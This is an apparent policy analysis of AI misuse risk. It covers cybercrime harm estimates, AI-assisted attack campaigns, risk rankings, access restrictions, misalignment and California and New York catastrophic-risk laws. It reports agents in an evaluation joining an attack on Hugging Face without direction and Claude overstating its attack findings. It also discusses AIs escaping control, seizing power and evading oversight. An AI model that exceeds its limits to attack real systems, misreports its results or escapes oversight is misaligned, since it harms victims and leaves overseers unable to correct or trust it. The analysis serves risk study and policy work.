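Anterola and colleagues set nearly all these inputs themselves. Downloadable weights double the harm because they set the exposure to 2, and vetting removes almost all of the harm because they assume few criminals get through. They assume vetting works less well against states, which can pose as legitimate customers, so the exposure under vetting rises from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other common crime, the $67.9 billion would fall to $30.7 billion.

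In Anterola and colleagues' model, the added harm grows surprisingly little as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that never completes the 32-step attack still adds $49.9 billion in harm, one that completes it 20% of the time adds $55.9 billion, and one that completes it 60% of the time adds $67.9 billion. The last figure is only about a third higher than the first because they attribute most of the added harm to crimes that don't need such a skilled AI.

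The assumption about volume matters more. AI is assumed to increase the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of attack, and the added harm grows in proportion to that increase. If the increase were ten times as large for every kind of attack, the added harm would be $679 billion, more than the whole assumed cost of cybercrime today. Criminals would run into other limits first, such as how much money they can launder. But a cautious guess about volume can easily leave out most of the effect of a system that works by itself.

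The simulated experts' reasons for expecting few extra attempts still apply when the AI is autonomous. Each additional intrusion leaves more traces for the police, and the operator still needs servers that investigators can't easily connect to one person. Autonomous AI removes the need to sit at a keyboard during each attack, so it should increase attempts most among operators who were limited by time, and less among those who held back for fear of arrest.

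### Campaigns by one person or a small group

Companies have published several cases that show how far operators got in practice. Anthropic reported the first two in the table, which it found among its own users, and Amazon reported the third.

| Reported | Operator | Reach | Known damage | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One criminal using Claude | At least 17 organisations | Stolen data and ransom demands, some above $500,000 | Chose the methods and directed the campaign |
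| November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Stolen data | Chose the targets and made four to six important decisions per attack |
| February 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal or small group using commercial AI services | Over 600 network devices in more than 55 countries | Stolen passwords and signs of preparation for ransomware | Directed the work and gave up on well-protected targets |

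In the first case, Claude wrote code and also helped decide which data to steal and how much to demand, work that a gang might otherwise divide among several people. The 17 victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Even so, a skilled human criminal could probably attack that many organisations with enough time.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the second case. If the remaining human work was what limited the group, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI, by the formula 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the AI's share of the work. But Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. The group was also state-backed, which makes it a poor proxy for a lone attacker.

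The third case comes closest to showing growth in breadth. Amazon judged that the operator had limited technical skill but reached a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The devices had weak passwords and were reachable from the internet. When the operator met better defences, they usually moved on to an easier target. We would expect this if AI makes it easier to try many targets but helps less with breaking into well-defended ones.

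Reach in the three cases can't be measured on one scale, because a hospital that loses its patients' records suffers more than a company with one compromised device. Companies also publish only the campaigns they catch, and they are less likely to catch operators who run downloaded models. The cases show that one person can reach dozens or hundreds of targets with AI, but they don't show how common this is or what the most successful operators have done.

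None of these operators is known to have run as many agents as were involved in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work on one attack, though it is not an example of misuse, because no criminal was in charge of them. If each agent used 100 million tokens, at the $85 AISI paid for that many with Opus 4.6, running 1,200 of them would cost about $100,000.

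### More victims or worse attacks?

The most costly cyberattacks before AI were already severe. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and made their computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States blamed Russian military intelligence and in 2020 charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

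Even if all 17 victims in the August 2025 case had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of NotPetya's damage. The victims' other costs would add to that figure. The other two campaigns have no published total. On this evidence, AI has helped small actors attack more victims, but people carried out the most damaging attack on record without it.

A single person could also do great damage long before AI. In 2000, a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which copied itself by email to millions of computers. Estimates of the damage are rough but run into billions of dollars. ILOVEYOU and NotPetya spread by themselves, so the damage didn't depend on how many hours their makers worked. An AI that saves its user labour adds less to such an attack than to extortion, where the criminal has to deal with each victim.

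AI might instead raise severity by helping small groups break into targets that only strong teams could reach before. Murray and colleagues looked for this by comparing attacks on small and large targets. In their ransomware models, AI attracted more attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. In their infrastructure models, it drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, especially at the higher level of capability, but successful attacks increased less there than at small facilities. Most of these estimates came from the simulated experts, so they reflect what someone might conclude from careful reasoning more than what attackers are doing.

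Anterola and colleagues' model can't settle this question, because it keeps the damage per successful attack fixed. Its starting figures for the largest attacks also look too high. They imply about 1.2 successful attacks a year that each cost $10 billion, or roughly one NotPetya every ten months, and six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure at $3 billion each, far more than have been recorded. The model is more useful for studying how more attacks would affect total losses than for estimating the worst case.

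Motive may explain part of the gap between recent campaigns and NotPetya. A criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to survive and pay, and has little reason to wreck thousands of companies at once, so their restraint doesn't show that they lacked the ability. Someone who did want to cause that much damage would need a flaw or a supplier that many organisations share. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for its ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

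A rise in severity would look different from the campaigns published so far. A small group without a state's resources would use AI to break into something that thousands of organisations depend on, and that one break-in would do as much damage as hundreds of separate break-ins did before. Counting victims alone could miss this change, because 600 weakly protected devices broken into one by one and 600 companies that share one compromised supplier give the same total. Investigators would also need to record how many separate break-ins the operator carried out and how much each one cost the victims.

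## Which risks come first under each view

Governments and AI companies can't guard against every misuse of AI equally well, so they have to decide what to prevent first. The right choice depends partly on how harm grows with capability.

If harm grows no faster than capability, one person with AI remains a limited threat, and most of the extra harm comes from more people committing familiar crimes. Fraud, extortion and ransomware are then the first risks to address. The remedies are mostly ordinary, such as freezing suspicious payments faster and making sure hospitals can keep treating patients when their computers fail. These remedies also work against criminals who don't use AI, so money spent on them isn't wasted if AI matters less than expected.

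If harm rises in steps, low losses today are only weak evidence that losses will be low next year, and developers have to prepare early. Suppose a new model arrives every four months, each one halves the failure rate at every stage of a 32-stage attack, and a safeguard takes a year to build. A developer that starts building the safeguard when the attack succeeds 3% of the time will finish when it succeeds 67% of the time. People who hold this view therefore want tests that detect partial progress, and safeguards that are ready before a model crosses a threshold.

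Some of those safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary. Amodei writes that even in its voluntary rules, Anthropic often set limits that seemed important in advance and silly afterwards. He wants governments to begin with transparency laws and add narrower rules as evidence builds, though he thinks it may soon be time for specific rules on biological weapons. Voluntary safeguards may not last. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money.

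If AGI changes the relation between AI capability and the harm one person can do, the priority is control over the few people who command the strongest systems, because they could switch off the filters that stop terrorists. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

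If the gap between attacker and defender matters most, defenders should get new systems early and have time to use them. Amodei sees some hope that cyber defence can keep up with attack, but he expects less from defences against a pathogen. Someone who shares that judgement would prioritise early access for software and prevention for biology.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a country faces threats from many weak criminals, a few people who could cause an epidemic, and one person who could seize control of the state.

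| | Weak criminals | Able to cause an epidemic | Able to seize the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that each succeeds in a year | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes per year | 500 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Capability each commands (*C*) | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose also that each success kills *C*^*b* people, so that the exponent *b* links capability to severity. The expected deaths per year are then:

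| Exponent *b* | Weak criminals | Epidemic | Seizure of the state | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 500 | 1.6 | 0.1 | Weak criminals |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 10 | Weak criminals |
| 1.5 | 500 | 1,600 | 1,000 | Epidemic |
| 2 | 500 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Seizure of the state |

The epidemic overtakes crime when *b* reaches about 1.3, and the seizure of power overtakes the epidemic at about 1.7. Nobody can measure *b* precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and its value would change if we measured capability on a different scale.

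The formula fits the epidemic least well, because a pathogen copies itself, so its maker's capability may have little effect on how many people it kills. If an epidemic kills a million people whatever *b* is, it causes 50,000 expected deaths a year and comes first until *b* reaches about 1.9. Someone who thinks harm is proportional to capability for every other risk could therefore still put biology first.

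The ranking also changes if we count the chance of an outcome that humanity can't recover from, such as extinction or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Suppose ordinary crime never leads to such an outcome, but 0.1% of epidemics and 10% of seizures of power do. The yearly chance is then 1 in 20,000 from epidemics and 1 in 10,000 from seizures of power. Seizures of power come first even if *b* is ½, where they cause the fewest expected deaths. But if 1% of epidemics led to such an outcome, the yearly chance from epidemics would be 1 in 2,000, and they would come first.

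Two people who accept every figure in these tables could therefore still disagree about priorities if one counts deaths and the other counts permanent losses. The largest risk also isn't always the best one to work on. For example, if *b* is 1.5, halving ordinary crime saves 250 lives a year, while reducing the chance of an epidemic by a tenth saves about 160.

### Published rankings

Amodei worries more, probably by a wide margin, about people using AI to seize power than about individuals and small groups using it to destroy. In his view, an actor who wants to seize power has to become stronger than everyone else, so the most dangerous candidates are those who are already powerful or closest to AI. Destruction only requires that attacking be much easier than defending, so he thinks that danger comes from the most numerous actors, who are mostly small.

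That explains whom to watch but not why seizing power is worse. Amodei seems to rank it as worse because it could be permanent, since he describes AI-enabled dictatorship as an attempt to take people's freedom away for good. This is closer to ranking risks by whether they can be reversed than by how many deaths to expect.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, has published an overview that puts war first. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, covers every catastrophe that results from human decisions about AI, and rates three main groups:

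| Group | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI causes or worsens | High | Moderate |
| Stable totalitarianism that spreads | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay, in which society becomes more fragile without one decisive disaster | Moderate to low | High |

Martin puts war first because new technologies have often done their worst damage in wars, and because AI could plausibly make wars more likely and more deadly. AI could speed up weapons development, or lead governments to believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. Automated military systems could also misjudge a situation and escalate it. Martin places terrorists with AI-designed weapons under decay, which has a lower severity rating, but treats the spread of such weapons as an exception to that rating.

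These ratings are first impressions, which Martin says come from intuition and judgement rather than rigorous analysis. The overview also draws on a survey of researchers whose median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

Martin and Amodei disagree most about totalitarianism. Martin considers it unlikely because totalitarian states have been rare. Amodei expects AI to free dictators from their need for willing helpers. If Amodei is right, the historical record is a poor guide to the future risk. Their categories also overlap, because a state that used AI to win a war could then impose a dictatorship on the losers.

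*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names but doesn't rank three threats (rival states, terrorists and loss of control over AI), and proposes different remedies. States would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance. The sabotage could be cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on datacentres. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would also compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their economies and armed forces. Against terrorists, the paper relies on the controls that Toner doubts can last.

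Deterrence is meant for the largest actors. It can work against a huge datacentre that rivals can find, but not against someone running a downloaded model at home. It may also do little for citizens whose own leader uses AI to repress them, because rival states might not think it worth risking a confrontation over.

### Judging how likely a misuse is

These rankings depend heavily on guesses about what people will do. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out a way to gather evidence in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

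Researchers first test whether an AI system can do a harmful task at all, usually by having experts try to get it to do the task once. If the experts fail, the system might still succeed with a better prompt or extra tools. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a system that comes close to doing the task counts as plausibly able to do it.

Researchers then measure how well the system does the task, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is compared with what attackers already have. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so Goldstein and Sastry think it was too early to draw conclusions about the risk.

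Finally, investigators look at who uses the system, what they do with it and how often. Expectations about this can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if encryption code became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide.

For cybercrime, researchers have evidence from all three stages. For biological attacks, they have tests of knowledge and a few laboratory trials, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that attackers had not yet used language models for biology. For the seizure of a state, they mostly have arguments about whether it is plausible, many of which concern systems that don't exist yet. The evidence is thinnest where the potential harm is greatest. Waiting for observed cases makes sense for fraud, because banks and police can learn from the early ones, but not for an outcome that nobody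 could reverse.

### Restricting access or widening it

Restricting access to the strongest AI limits what small actors can do, but it leaves more power with whoever still has access. Wide access does the reverse. In the invented comparison, suppose that restrictions prevent 90% of epidemics but double the chance that someone seizes the state. If *b* is 1.5, the restrictions prevent about 1,400 deaths a year and cause 1,000. If *b* is 2, they prevent 45,000 and cause 100,000. The yearly chance of an irreversible outcome rises from about 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 4,900 for both values of *b*.

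The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where one success could kill millions and a developer can't take back published weights. Inspectors can also watch a few companies more easily than millions of users. Governments that agree on little else might cooperate on such restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every state has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. Amodei, who doubts most international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception because dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either.

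But enforcing restrictions can also be dangerous. Martin describes a path to totalitarianism in which a government builds a surveillance system it needs against rogue actors, then keeps extending it. Amodei also warns that an overreaction to AI-enabled terrorism could produce an autocratic surveillance state.

Supporters of wide access can argue that nobody should have to trust the few people who would otherwise control the strongest AI. A balance of power between states isn't enough to prevent this because, as Amodei points out, several powers could hold one another in check while each represses its own population. Wide access also helps hospitals, small companies and independent researchers, who might never get onto a list of trusted users.

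Even if everyone can download the same system, the owner of a datacentre can run far more copies of it. If power depends mainly on computing, wide access could help small attackers while doing little to restrain the powerful. But if open models catch up within months, restricting access delays small attackers only briefly, and the public loses the benefits of access in the meantime.

Vetted access is a compromise in which a developer checks who its customers are and gives some of them, such as software makers and public health laboratories, abilities that the general public doesn't get. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 this way, to selected security partners. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that developers could also vary how closely they monitor users, for example between verified and suspicious ones. They note that closer monitoring reduces users' privacy, and no developer can monitor a model that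 people run on their own machines.

At its best, vetting gives defenders most of the benefit and keeps out most criminals, although the estimate that it removes nearly all the added cyber harm depends on assumed inputs. But whoever decides which customers to trust could exclude competitors or critics, and checks on customers don't restrain the developer. Vetting would therefore work better with outside audits of the developer, a way to appeal refusals, and a rule that no single person can direct a large share of the company's computing power. Amodei suggests that companies also promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

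### When the AI itself is the greater threat

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. Misalignment matters more under the view that AGI changes the relation between AI capability and the harm one person can do, because an AI that can plan and carry out vast harm for one person, without human accomplices, could also do it without anyone directing it.

Suppose that any attempt to cause a catastrophe with AGI succeeds with probability *c*, whether a person or the AI makes the attempt. The risk from misuse is *c* times the chance that a person tries, and the risk from misalignment is *c* times the chance that the AI tries. A more capable system raises both risks by the same factor, so which risk is larger depends only on who is more likely to try.

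As an invented example, suppose that in a given year each controller has a 1% chance of trying to cause harm and the AI has a 5% chance. With ten controllers, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 10%, so misuse comes first. With three, it is about 3%, so misalignment comes first. Concentrating control therefore reduces the risk of misuse without making the AI safer, and it may leave fewer outsiders able to notice that something is wrong with the AI.

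This reasoning fails when the AI still needs people. A terrorist can do the laboratory work that a sub-AGI tool can't, but a tool acting alone would have to control robots or recruit people to do it. Misuse therefore comes first for biological attacks as long as they require hands-on work. AI needs less help in cyber operations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no criminal directing them.

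Estimates of how likely an AI is to try to cause harm are as uncertain as estimates of human motives. Amodei rejects the argument that training on many kinds of tasks will inevitably make AI seek power, partly because it depends on the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. But he thinks models could develop destructive behaviour in stranger ways, for instance by imitating rebellious AIs in science fiction or taking a moral idea to an extreme. He considers misalignment a real risk but doesn't claim that it is probable.

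Some remedies work against both threats. If several people have to approve an AI's most consequential actions, neither a rogue executive nor a misaligned system can easily act alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue similarly that a state endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of a highly capable AI, so the rivals have reason to stop the project.

### What California and New York count as catastrophic

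California and New York were the first two US states to pass safety and transparency laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity. A model must be at foreseeable risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

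- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The amended RAISE Act has the same limits and three routes, according to the New York State Senate's text. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Both states had considered a higher limit. It was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and 100 or more in New York's original bill, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

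The laws come closest to the view that harm rises in steps. They count only single incidents above a fixed size, and they require large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Smaller incidents don't count, however large their combined losses. If 20,000 separate frauds cost $100,000 each, victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the $1 billion limit. The definition also doesn't distinguish an attack that kills 51 people from an epidemic that kills millions.

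The cyber route applies only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would seem to exclude a criminal who closely directed an AI to cause $5 billion of damage. For weapons, the definition covers a model that merely helps a person.

Neither definition covers much of what worries people who think AGI changes the relation between capability and harm. For example, someone could take over a state without killing 50 people or destroying property. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and New York's definition of a developer covers only people and nongovernmental organisations. Both laws do require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

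The laws hardly address the gap between attackers and defenders. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to cover giving defenders early access. The laws do exclude information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, which resembles Goldstein and Sastry's comparison with the tools attackers already have.

Both laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will match today's largest ones, and the laws will miss them. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it isn't required to review the severity limit.

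Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud to the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would use the same computing limit as the state laws. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now plans to let more protective state laws stand.
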